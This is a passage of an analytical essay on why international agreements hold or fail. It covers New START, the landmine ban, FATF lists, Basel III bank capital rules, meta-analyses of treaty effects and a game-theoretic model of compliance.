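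Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted a weapon. Inspectors chose a base at short notice, received a count of the warheads on each missile there and checked the count for one missile. A government that lied about many missiles would therefore have run a high risk of being caught.

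Unlike many tariff ceilings, these limits were close to what the two governments had. In September 2022 Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States reported 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit. To reach that number, the United States had disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines and converted 41 bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The treaty changed what the American military did, although no one knows how many weapons either country would have deployed without it.

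Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach. President Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending the treaty, though the Russian foreign ministry said later that day that Russia would keep to the limits. Russia accused the United States of non-compliance, and had long complained that it could not confirm the American conversions were irreversible.

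New START allowed withdrawal but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and barring Russian inspectors. This is the kind of remedy the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides, and it deprived Russia of something of value. But it also left each side relying on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the other was keeping to the limits. The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which the parties used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

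### The landmine ban

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that a person's weight or touch can set off. Members had four years to destroy their stocks. They report on their progress every year, and a majority can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, though they have never done so. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. The treaty therefore does not bind many of the armies most likely to want mines.

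Finland was a partial exception. It has a land border of more than 1,300 km with Russia and had long relied on mines to defend it, yet it joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five members to leave the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, arguing that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. No member penalised the five, and none had legal grounds to do so. The treaty had worked while the five felt fairly safe and so had least use for mines.

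### Leaving lawfully

Most security treaties have an exit clause, and several use nearly the same words. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party makes that judgement itself, as the United States claims the right to do under the WTO's security exception.

| Treaty | Notice required | Withdrawals |
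|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | none |
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| New START | 3 months | none before it expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Landmine ban | 6 months, but not during an armed conflict | five states, 2025 to 2026 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, 1936 |

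The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. The more recent treaties require little notice of withdrawal, even compared with other kinds of treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which a notice period of four months ranked at the 28th percentile, so the NPT's three months is shorter than most.

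A short notice period matters less if the state still has a lot of work to do when the treaty stops binding it. The time that others have to respond is roughly

notice period + time needed to finish the weapon after leaving

A treaty gives more warning of a new weapon if it bans the early stages of the work as well as the last ones. Suppose a weapon takes 24 months to build and a state must give three months' notice before leaving the treaty. If the treaty bans every stage and the state obeys until it leaves, its rivals have 27 months from the notice until the weapon is finished. If the treaty bans only the last two months of work, the state can do the rest while still a member, and its rivals have five months. The NPT is closer to the second case because it lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and enrichment is one of the slowest parts of making a bomb. An Iranian withdrawal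 would therefore give other states much less warning than a withdrawal by a country with no enrichment plants.

Withdrawal also makes the record of these treaties look better than it is, as with Canada's exit from Kyoto, because a state that gives notice and then builds the weapon has broken no rule. The treaty constrained that state only in quiet years, and not in the crisis that the other parties feared when they signed.

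Removing the exit clause would not solve this. Finke argues that states with too little freedom to leave are more likely to violate a treaty, and some would refuse to join. As a compromise, the landmine ban allows withdrawal, but not while the departing state is at war. Ukraine, a member when Russia invaded, therefore could not withdraw. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension. Several other members objected. The rule also gives a threatened government a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did.

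## Financial standards that are obeyed without being binding

The main international standards on money laundering and bank capital are not legally binding, so they have no exit clauses, and a government could ignore them without breaking a treaty. Yet more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to apply the money-laundering standards, and most of the world's large banks operate under national versions of the capital standards. This makes the standards a useful test of how much legal status matters. If governments follow them about as well as they follow treaties, something other than legal duty must account for much of the compliance.

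### How a list of countries became a penalty

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money. In 1989 the G7 group of rich democracies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against it. The FATF later took on terrorist financing too. Under its 40 recommendations, governments should make both activities crimes, require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments, and find out who really owns companies.

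Experts from other countries read each government's laws, visit for about two weeks, and grade the government on every FATF recommendation. Under a method adopted in 2013, they also grade whether the laws work in practice, for example whether prosecutors bring cases. A country with poor grades normally gets about a year to improve, and if serious gaps remain, the FATF may put it on a public list.

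Countries on FATF's *grey list* (2026) have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates and are monitored more closely. In June 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined the list, and Algeria and Namibia left it after completing their plans, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). The worst cases go on a black list, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, in which FATF urges all countries to apply stricter checks to business with them and, in the most serious cases, counter-measures.

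The FATF can't fine anyone. Any financial cost comes mostly from foreign banks. A bank in a small country usually makes dollar payments through an account at a larger bank abroad, and the larger bank keeps that account only if it pays:

profit on the account = fees − cost of checks − expected fines

Suppose the larger bank earns $200,000 a year in fees from the account, spends $100,000 on checks and expects fines to average $20,000. It makes $80,000 a year. If a listing raises the cost of checks to $170,000 and the expected fines to $50,000, the bank loses $20,000 a year and has a reason to close the account, even though no government has ordered it to.

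Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that this pressure changes national laws. To test whether listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing, she used a duration model, which estimates the chance that a country without such a law will pass one in the next period. With invented figures, if 10 percent of unlisted countries without the law pass it each year and 30 percent of listed ones do, then 27 percent of the unlisted countries and 66 percent of the listed ones will have it after three years. Morse found that international banks had moved resources away from listed states, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws.

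Selection could explain part of this result. The FATF lists countries with weak laws, so these countries have more left to do, and governments on the grey list have already promised reforms. Some of these governments would have passed the laws without any pressure from banks.

In 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which legally obliges every member state to make terrorist financing a crime. Many states still had no adequate law years later. If Morse is right, a public list with no legal force got governments to act when a binding duty had not. But the duty may have helped by making the FATF's demand harder to reject, so terrorist financing is not a pure test of whether a non-binding rule works.

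### Whether banks really react

The evidence that listing drives money away is mixed. Records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, show that countries added to the grey list receive up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments, but the number they send doesn't change. The drop is more likely in payments from countries whose own controls are weak, which is not what one would expect if cautious banks in rich, well-regulated countries were causing it.

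Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated the test on cross-border bank liabilities (what banks owe to customers and banks abroad) and found that the effect of listing disappeared with fuller data.

This does not refute the finding about laws. A finance minister may hurry a bill through parliament because she fears that banks will leave, whether or not they would. Banks may also react when the poor review comes out, months before the listing, so a comparison around the listing date would miss the change. Or the reforms may owe more to the action plan's deadlines and repeated visits than to pressure from banks, as the managerial school would expect. If the penalty works only because governments overestimate it, it will weaken as they learn how small it is.

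Morse expects market pressure to work when banks trust the assessor and the country is competing for foreign money. Iran, which sanctions have largely cut off from international banking, has little left to lose from a listing. It reported to the FATF four times in 2024 and 2025 without any material change in the status of its action plan.

### Laws that governments pass and do not apply

Passing a law is the easiest part of the standard for outsiders to check. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96 percent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. But leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed staff helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, leaked from a law firm, exposed banks and lawyers around the world who routinely broke the rules. Field experiments have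 also found that banks often fail to screen risky customers as the law requires, with wealthy countries among the worst.

According to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, the FATF's 2025 report on terrorist financing found major or structural deficiencies in how nearly 70 percent of assessed jurisdictions prosecute the crime. The 96 percent figure is for a different crime, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how many laws go unused. But the deficiencies do show that a government can satisfy the legal part of the standard long before it catches many offenders.

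The FATF's effect on laws is therefore clearer than its effect on crime. New laws still matter, because prosecutors need them to bring cases. But a listed government has a strong reason to make changes that reviewers can see, and less reason to pay for investigators afterwards.

The lists also work best against countries that are easy to pressure. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States has never been on either list, and no bank could easily stop doing business with the country that issues the dollar. FATF membership does not by itself protect a country, since South Africa and Turkey were both members when they were put on the grey list.

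### How bank capital standards become law

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually consider capital an expensive way to fund loans, so each government is tempted to require less capital from its own banks to help them undercut foreign rivals, even though a large bank's failure can spread losses abroad. This resembles the temptation to raise tariffs.

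The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, has published common minimum standards since 1988. Its conclusions have no legal force and, as Raustiala (2005) notes in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, the committee never intended them to have any. The core rule is

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Risk weights make a risky loan count for more than a safe one in the total that determines how much capital a bank needs. Large banks may calculate some of the weights with their own models, which tend to give lower totals. The last part of Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, limits this advantage by requiring a bank's total to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. Suppose the standard weights give €80 billion and a bank's models give €40 billion. The floor raises the bank's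 total to €58 billion, so the capital it must hold, 8 percent of the total, rises by 45 percent, from €3.2 billion to €4.64 billion.

Governments put the standards into effect through their ordinary procedures. The European Union passes legislation, and an arm of the Bank of England writes the rules in Britain. In the United States, three agencies publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. Banks are then bound under national rules, but governments still have no duty to one another to apply the standards.

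The Basel Committee has teams from other members compare each country's rules with the standard and publish a grade. In 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted banks' derivatives contracts with many companies from a capital charge. The European Union faced no penalty and kept the exemption when it rewrote its law a decade later.

### Late adoption in London, Brussels and Washington

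Committee members had agreed to apply the last part of Basel III from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The largest Western financial centres all missed it:

| Jurisdiction | Most of the rules | Rules on trading losses |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since January 2025, with the floor rising in stages | Postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Postponed to January 2027 | January 2027, or 2028 for new rules on banks' own models |
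| United States | No final rule by early December 2026 | Same |

American regulators first proposed much higher capital requirements than banks would accept. Their 2023 proposal might have raised requirements by as much as 20 percent, while the March 2026 version would lower them by about 5 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the new proposal would also raise the threshold for applying the reforms in full from $100 billion of assets to $700 billion. According to RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the agencies maintain that capital would stay far above its level before the 2008 crisis.

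By 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finish the rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December.

The standard's influence is still visible in the American reversal. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the proposals as formally rescinding the 2023 plan while implementing the Basel Committee's reforms. An administration that openly broke its WTO commitments on tariffs chose to present lighter bank rules as a version of an international standard that does not bind it. But a standard this flexible may constrain very little. Only a detailed comparison of the final rule with the Basel text can show how much of the standard remains.

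The delays also spread between countries. When Britain postponed its rules in January 2025, its regulator cited uncertainty about American plans, and the European Union delayed its trading rules for similar reasons. In the 1980s, the same concern about competition had pushed countries toward a common standard. The United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard in 1987, and other countries had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The Basel Committee reached its first accord the following year. The need for access to those markets helped create the standard, but that pressure is much weaker when the United States itself hesitates.

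### What binding form could add

Neither the FATF's standards nor the Basel Committee's are binding, but states' compliance with the two differs a great deal. Small countries facing an FATF listing change their laws, while large financial centres miss Basel deadlines without penalty. Legal form can't explain that difference, but binding standards might still have improved compliance in both cases.

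One argument for a treaty is that ratification takes effort, so getting one through the legislature is clearer evidence of support at home than a central banker's signature. Courts can also use a treaty in ways they cannot use a recommendation, as Britain's highest court did when it decided which torture charges against Pinochet could go ahead. And a treaty binds later governments until they withdraw, whereas a pledge, such as a voluntary commitment on AI, lasts only as long as those in office want to keep it.

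This last advantage is easy to exaggerate. The United States took one year to withdraw from the Paris Agreement, and its 2025 tariffs broke WTO rules without it leaving the WTO. A treaty would have made the missed deadline a breach, which other governments could have cited and perhaps answered with restrictions on American banks, but it would not have forced the Federal Reserve to adopt the 2023 proposal.

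Guzman, in *The Design of International Agreements*, explains why states might not want this. Binding form, dispute settlement and monitoring all make breaches less likely by making them more costly. But when a breach happens anyway, the extra cost is often a loss for the parties as a group. Retaliatory tariffs, for example, hurt consumers on both sides. In simplified form, making an agreement binding is worthwhile when

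fall in the chance of breach × harm from a breach > remaining chance of breach × extra loss from the penalty

Suppose a breach does 100 units of harm, and making an agreement binding cuts the probability of a breach from 30 to 20 percent. This reduces the expected harm by 10. If the penalty for a breach leaves the parties jointly worse off by 40, the expected loss from penalties is 8, so a binding treaty is better than a nonbinding pledge. If the penalty leaves them worse off by 60, the expected loss is 12, and the pledge is better. States that cannot predict whether they will be able to comply should therefore be wary of binding themselves.

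### Whether binding form makes promises smaller

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose work Raustiala cites, set out several other advantages of softer agreements. States can conclude them more easily, give up less sovereignty and compromise when they disagree. They can also learn as they go. The Basel Committee rewrote its 1988 accord in 2004 and again after the 2008 crisis, without asking dozens of legislatures to ratify each version. But a treaty can be flexible too, as the Montreal Protocol's majority-vote rule shows.

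Raustiala separates three features that people often treat as one: whether an agreement is legally binding, how much change it demands, and how it monitors and punishes violations. An agreement can have any one of these without the others. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on nuclear warheads that put into law cuts their presidents had already announced, so it had little of what Downs and colleagues, whom Raustiala cites, call depth. The FATF's recommendations impose no legal duty, but they set demanding standards and are backed by regular inspections and a public list. The Paris Agreement binds states to submit plans but not to meet their targets.

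If governments are more cautious when an agreement is binding, they may make weaker promises or accept weaker monitoring. Food standards offer some evidence of this. Governments had long agreed on non-binding standards through a United Nations body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission. In 1995 the new WTO agreement on food safety gave those standards legal weight, because a member that follows them is presumed to comply with the agreement. That July the commission approved standards for growth hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29. The hormone dispute began before the WTO existed, so the new legal weight was not the only cause of the split, but it gave governments more reason to fight over the text.

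Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) suggests that states sign so many treaties because campaigners and other domestic groups want "real" treaties and governments supply them. Non-binding agreements do seem most common in technical fields where these groups have little presence, such as bank capital. But the explanation assumes that the groups know little about international law, which the same post doubts. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adds that binding and non-binding rules can also support each other, as Resolution 1373 and the FATF's list may have done, and that governments can use a non-binding rule to undermine a binding one they dislike.

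The IMF's currency rules come closest to isolating the effect of a legal duty, because the IMF urged all its members to free their payments from restrictions but only some had accepted the duty to do so under Article VIII. Most estimates suggest that accepting it made restrictions less likely, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 20. A gain of that size could justify making an agreement binding, but not if states would then promise far less. Suppose states would pledge to cut something by 20 percent and deliver 60 percent of that cut, but would accept only a 10 percent cut in a treaty and deliver 90 percent of it. The pledge would lead to a 12 percent cut and the treaty to a 9 percent cut, even though the treaty had a much better compliance rate.

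## What separates treaties that hold from treaties that fail

Treaties differ from one another in many ways at once, so no single one can show why some change what states do and others don't. Pooling research on many treaties might do better. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, and his team published the first review to try this across policy fields. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the team ended up analysing 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

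Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the team found no measurable effect on average. Some treaties were associated with harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had worse human rights records and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them, much as Hathaway argued about treaties against torture.

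The team also compared treaties with and without four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. The team defined these narrowly, as the prospect of a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion, from a court, committee or other legal authority. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a mechanism. Penalties may still explain compliance with them, because a trading partner can raise its tariffs and an investor can leave even if the treaty doesn't provide for it.

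### Combining torture scores with trade figures

To average the effects of unlike treaties, a reviewer has to put them on one scale. The plan that Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, published in advance used the standardised mean difference:

(average outcome with the treaty − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

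A reviewer can compare treaties' effects on different outcomes by dividing each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it usually varies. Suppose one treaty cuts emissions by 2 tonnes per person, where the standard deviation is 10 tonnes, and another improves a torture score by half a point, where the standard deviation is 1 point. The effects are 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, which are small and moderate by a common rule of thumb. The reviewer can then average them, giving more weight to precise estimates, and test whether treaties with features such as enforcement tend to have larger effects.

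The published review used Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty is estimated to cut emissions by 2 tonnes, with a standard error of 1 tonne, Z is 2. With four times as much independent data, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and Z would rise to 4, even though the treaty's effect was the same. Z-statistics are therefore better for judging whether a treaty had any effect than for comparing the sizes of different treaties' effects.

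The evidence is also thin. With 82 studies and 53 treaties, most treaties can have had only one or two studies each. By contrast, Campos and colleagues drew on 71 papers about one treaty system and one outcome, trade. Their average of 23 percent had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 32 percent, and they found no sign that researchers had held back unwelcome results. Even so, individual estimates ranged from huge losses to huge gains, which suggests that one or two studies of a human rights treaty cannot settle much. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties outside trade and finance either did not work or have had too little rigorous study to show that they did.

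Selection can distort every study in the pool. To test how much, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of subjects such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They added GATT or WTO membership to each model as a variable, though it should have had little to do with the outcome. At the significance level they used, about 10 percent of the models should have shown a statistically significant effect by chance, but about 34 percent did. When they used a treaty on trade in endangered species instead, joining it appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 percent. The usual statistical corrections for selection did not reliably remove these false results, and sometimes created new ones.

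This casts doubt on one of the review's more surprising findings. Among studies of social outcomes, GATT membership was associated with two of the largest benefits, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. Trade might have caused these benefits, but so might whatever leads a country to join the GATT. Selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is. If it did so here, treaties in the five fields that showed no effect did even worse than the results suggest. The torture convention may be an exception, because selection probably made it look less effective than it was.

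Security treaties are especially hard to judge this way. The best result of a treaty against nuclear weapons is that nobody builds one, which leaves researchers nothing to count. Some of the worst breaches may also be missing from the data. A researcher coding compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 would probably have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant, though it was secretly running a biological weapons program. In their plan, Hoffman and his co-authors had predicted larger effects for treaties on security and the economy than for those on welfare or the environment. The prediction held only for economic treaties, and poor data may be part of the reason it failed for security treaties.

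The finding about enforcement is also weakened by the fact that governments do not add penalties to treaties at random, and may accept them only where they expect to comply. The finding that treaties from smaller negotiating forums did better has a similar problem. Poirier acknowledges that these groups, of fewer than five or so countries, may have been like-minded from the start. Poirier and Hoffman advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms, but their evidence shows only that nobody has demonstrated that complaint procedures, oversight or transparency rules are enough on their own.

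Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman infers that treaties work mainly during negotiations, by changing what governments regard as normal. *Before Ratification* instead proposes that a state that expects to gain from a treaty may change its policies early to encourage other states to ratify. Governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, in which case the treaty had little effect.

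### What the tobacco convention did to smoking

Three years before the review, Hoffman's team evaluated a single treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The 2003 convention binds 181 countries and promotes tobacco taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free buildings and health warnings, but it has no enforcement mechanism. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compiles figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together account for more than 95 percent of the world's consumption.

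Smoking had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2003 would have made the treaty look responsible for a decline that had already begun. The study instead tested whether the decline sped up after 2003. If the average adult smoked 1,500 cigarettes one year, 1,480 the next and 1,450 the year after, the yearly changes were −20 and −30. If the treaty worked, these changes should have become more negative than their earlier trend implied.

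After 2003, the yearly change in cigarette consumption was about 24 cigarettes per adult higher than the old trend implied (95 percent confidence interval −1 to 49), so consumption did not start falling faster. Moving the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the tobacco convention became binding in each country gave much the same result.

A second method predicted each country's smoking after 2003 from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that had held before. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 cigarettes a year more than predicted. But the prediction's 95 percent range extended 364 cigarettes above its central estimate, so the average adult might have smoked about 210 more a year without the treaty, and the method could have missed this useful effect.

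The world average also combines opposite changes in richer and poorer countries. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in poor and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and his co-authors suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, which would resemble the way some emissions moved abroad under Kyoto. But rising incomes in Asia were also making cigarettes more affordable, and the European Union required new members to adopt strict tobacco laws. Either could have produced much of the difference without the convention.

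Nearly every country was exposed to the convention at once, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison, and its results depend on how well earlier trends predict later ones. The design was still more careful than most. At the time, a search of all statistical evaluations of international law had found only one other quasi-experiment (a study that imitates an experiment by using a sudden change), and it concerned tax treaties between pairs of countries.

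Tobacco taxes and advertising bans reduce smoking where governments implement them, but the study found no evidence that a treaty recommending them made governments worldwide implement them sooner. Weak administrations and the lack of any penalty could both explain this, so the managerial school and its critics can each cite the result as support.

### When a promise enforces itself

Some treaties hold without a court or committee to impose penalties, because each party expects that cheating would end the others' cooperation. Whether that expectation is enough depends on five quantities:

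- R is what a state gets in each period while everyone complies.
- T is what it gets in each period while it cheats and nobody has responded.
- P is what it gets in each period after cooperation has ended.
- d is the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- k is the number of periods it can cheat before the others respond.

A state that always complies gets R now, dR next period, d²R after that, and so on. The sum is R ÷ (1 − d). A state that cheats gets T for k periods and then P for ever. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) to simplify, compliance pays if

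R ≥ T × (1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ

which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The right-hand side compares what the state gains by cheating with what it loses when the others stop cooperating. Suppose R is 3, T is 5 and P is 1. Cheating gains 2 per period until the others respond, and their response then costs the cheater 4 per period compared with getting away with it, so dᵏ must be at least 0.5. If they respond after one period, any state that values the next period at half the present one or more will comply. If they take five periods, d must be about 0.87. A bigger temptation makes delay much more dangerous:

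| Periods before the others respond | Lowest d that sustains compliance if T = 5 | Lowest d if T = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The formula assumes that punishment may begin too late but then never ends, whereas Downs and colleagues assumed that it begins at once but may end too soon. Under both assumptions, a state that gains more from cheating is harder to hold to its promise. The delay k runs from the breach to the response, including the time other states spend arguing about what to do. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration quickly, but k was still long because the Security Council imposed no sanctions for more than a decade. If nobody ever responds, the cheater keeps collecting T, and compliance is not worthwhile however patient the state is. The formula also fails if the breach itself destroys other states' power to punish.

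Compliance depends on the d of the government in office. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that a state may last indefinitely, but its government expects to be gone much sooner and may ignore consequences that fall on its successors. With T at 5, a state whose d is 0.95 would comply even if the others took 13 periods to respond. Suppose its government is equally patient but also faces a 25 percent chance of losing office each period. Its effective d is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and it will cheat if the response takes more than two periods. An unpopular government near the end of its term therefore can't be relied on to keep a treaty whose breaches take years to detect.

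### The cases side by side

Each column in the next table relates to part of the formula. Detection affects k, and P depends on which states or firms can punish cheating. Domestic groups that want the rule kept make cheating less attractive to the government, while deeper promises usually make it more attractive. The table omits the Paris Agreement because its emissions targets are not binding.

| Regime | Gain from cheating | Speed of detection | Who can punish | Domestic allies of the rule | Depth of the promise | Outcome |
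|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO trade rules | Moderate | Fast, though rulings take years | The winning state | Exporters, firms that use imports | Varies with the tariff ceiling | Most losers complied; the United States broke major rules in 2025 |
| IMF currency rule | High in a crisis | Fast | Investors, rarely the IMF | Traders, courts | Moderate | Probably a modest effect |
| Torture convention | High for a threatened regime | Slow or never | Almost nobody abroad | Courts and campaigners, where free | Deep for abusive states | Effect likely only in some countries |
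| Montreal Protocol | Low to moderate | Over five years for CFC-11 | Other members, through trade and aid | Makers of substitutes | Modest, then deep | Production of the chemicals down about 99% |
| Kyoto Protocol | High | Fairly fast | Nobody, once a state leaves | Environmental groups | Deep for some, none for Russia | Lower emissions at home; Canada left |
| Tobacco convention | Moderate | Fast for laws | Nobody | Health groups | Moderate | No faster decline worldwide |
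| Biological weapons | High | Over a decade | Security Council, subject to veto | Few | Deep for the Soviet Union | Massive secret breach |
| Chemical weapons | High | Fast for declared stocks, slow for hidden ones | Mostly powerful states acting alone | Few | Deep | 72,000 tonnes destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Very high | Months to years | Security Council, powerful allies | Varied | Deep for states that want the bomb | Probably fewer weapons programmes |
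| New START | Moderate | Fast while inspections lasted | The other party | Few | Modest | Limits held for years; inspections collapsed |
| Landmine ban | High near Russia | Uncertain | Nobody in practice | Campaigners | Deep for Finland, shallow for many | 55 million mines destroyed; five states left |
| FATF standards | Moderate | Every few years | Foreign banks, perhaps | Finance ministries | Moderate | Laws passed, weakly applied |
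| Bank capital standards | Moderate | Fast | Nobody in practice | Regulators | Moderate | Late and diluted in large centres |

The entries for temptation and depth are rough judgements influenced by hindsight, because it's easy to infer from a state's cheating that it was strongly tempted. The entries for detection and punishment are firmer because they rest mostly on what inspectors, courts and other governments did.

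Fast detection is not enough to make a treaty hold. Other governments could see that the United States had raised its tariffs in 2025, that Canada was missing its Kyoto target and that Britain had postponed its bank rules, but in each case they either could not or would not impose serious consequences.

Whether states can punish a treaty violator depends partly on whether they can do so without harming others. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* distinguishes "club reciprocity", where states deny a benefit to the violator alone, from "collective reciprocity", where their response also affects everyone else. A WTO member can put tariffs on one country's goods. But if other states had responded to Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto by burning more coal, they would have harmed themselves and every state that was complying. The paper's unqualified claim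 that climate treaties have failed to cut members' emissions is too strong if Kyoto lowered domestic emissions by about 7 percent, but the distinction still explains why Kyoto could do so little to keep states from leaving. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by adding a trade ban, which let members deny a benefit to outsiders alone.

Punishing a country through trade doesn't guarantee results. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) note in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* that after almost four decades of research, scholars have not agreed on which conditions make sanctions succeed, or how much each condition matters.

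### Whether reputation fills the gap

Some treaties seem to have influenced states that no one was ready to punish. Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) explains this through reputation. As Thompson summarises the theory, Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have three reasons to comply: if they cheat, other states may stop cooperating, retaliate, or no longer trust them enough to make new agreements. Guzman puts most weight on the loss of trust. Other states lose nothing by lowering their opinion of a cheater, so reputation should work even where no one is willing to bear the burden of sanctions.

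In the formula, a bad reputation lowers P. If a known cheater also loses 2 per period in other agreements, P falls from 1 to −1, and dᵏ has to reach only 0.33. With a delay of five periods, the lowest d that sustains compliance falls from 0.87 to 0.80. The effect is limited because a state's reputation can't suffer until somebody discovers the breach.

Guzman argues that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation on other subjects too, though less on less related ones. Brewster doubts that the damage spreads so widely, because other governments look at why a state broke its promise. If voters elect a Green party, for instance, the new government may be less likely to keep a trade agreement that limits environmental rules and more likely to keep an environmental one. A change of government can also repair a state's reputation quickly if outsiders blamed the previous leaders and can see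 that they have left. And if a treaty needs every state to take part, excluding one that cheats defeats its purpose.

The cases mostly support her. When the United States broke its tariff commitments in 2025, its partners hurried to sign new deals with it. They acted under pressure, because they needed the American market more than they needed a partner that had kept its commitments. The United States had also left the Paris Agreement and rejoined in 2021 without difficulty. Even after Russia admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme, other governments accepted it into the chemical weapons treaty, and the United States later agreed to New START with it. Both treaties had inspections, so distrust may have led other states to ask Russia for more proof rather than refuse to make agreements with it.

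There is better evidence for narrower kinds of reputation, such as reputation with investors, which Simmons thought governments followed the IMF's currency rule to protect. China acted against illegal CFC-11 production after scientists exposed it, even though no one imposed trade sanctions. Governments also try to leave treaties lawfully. Canada gave a year's notice before leaving Kyoto, and Finland and Poland waited six months for their withdrawals from the landmine ban to take effect, although no one was likely to punish them for breaking either treaty. They seem to have wanted to avoid breaking the law, though their own courts and laws may have mattered more than opinion abroad.

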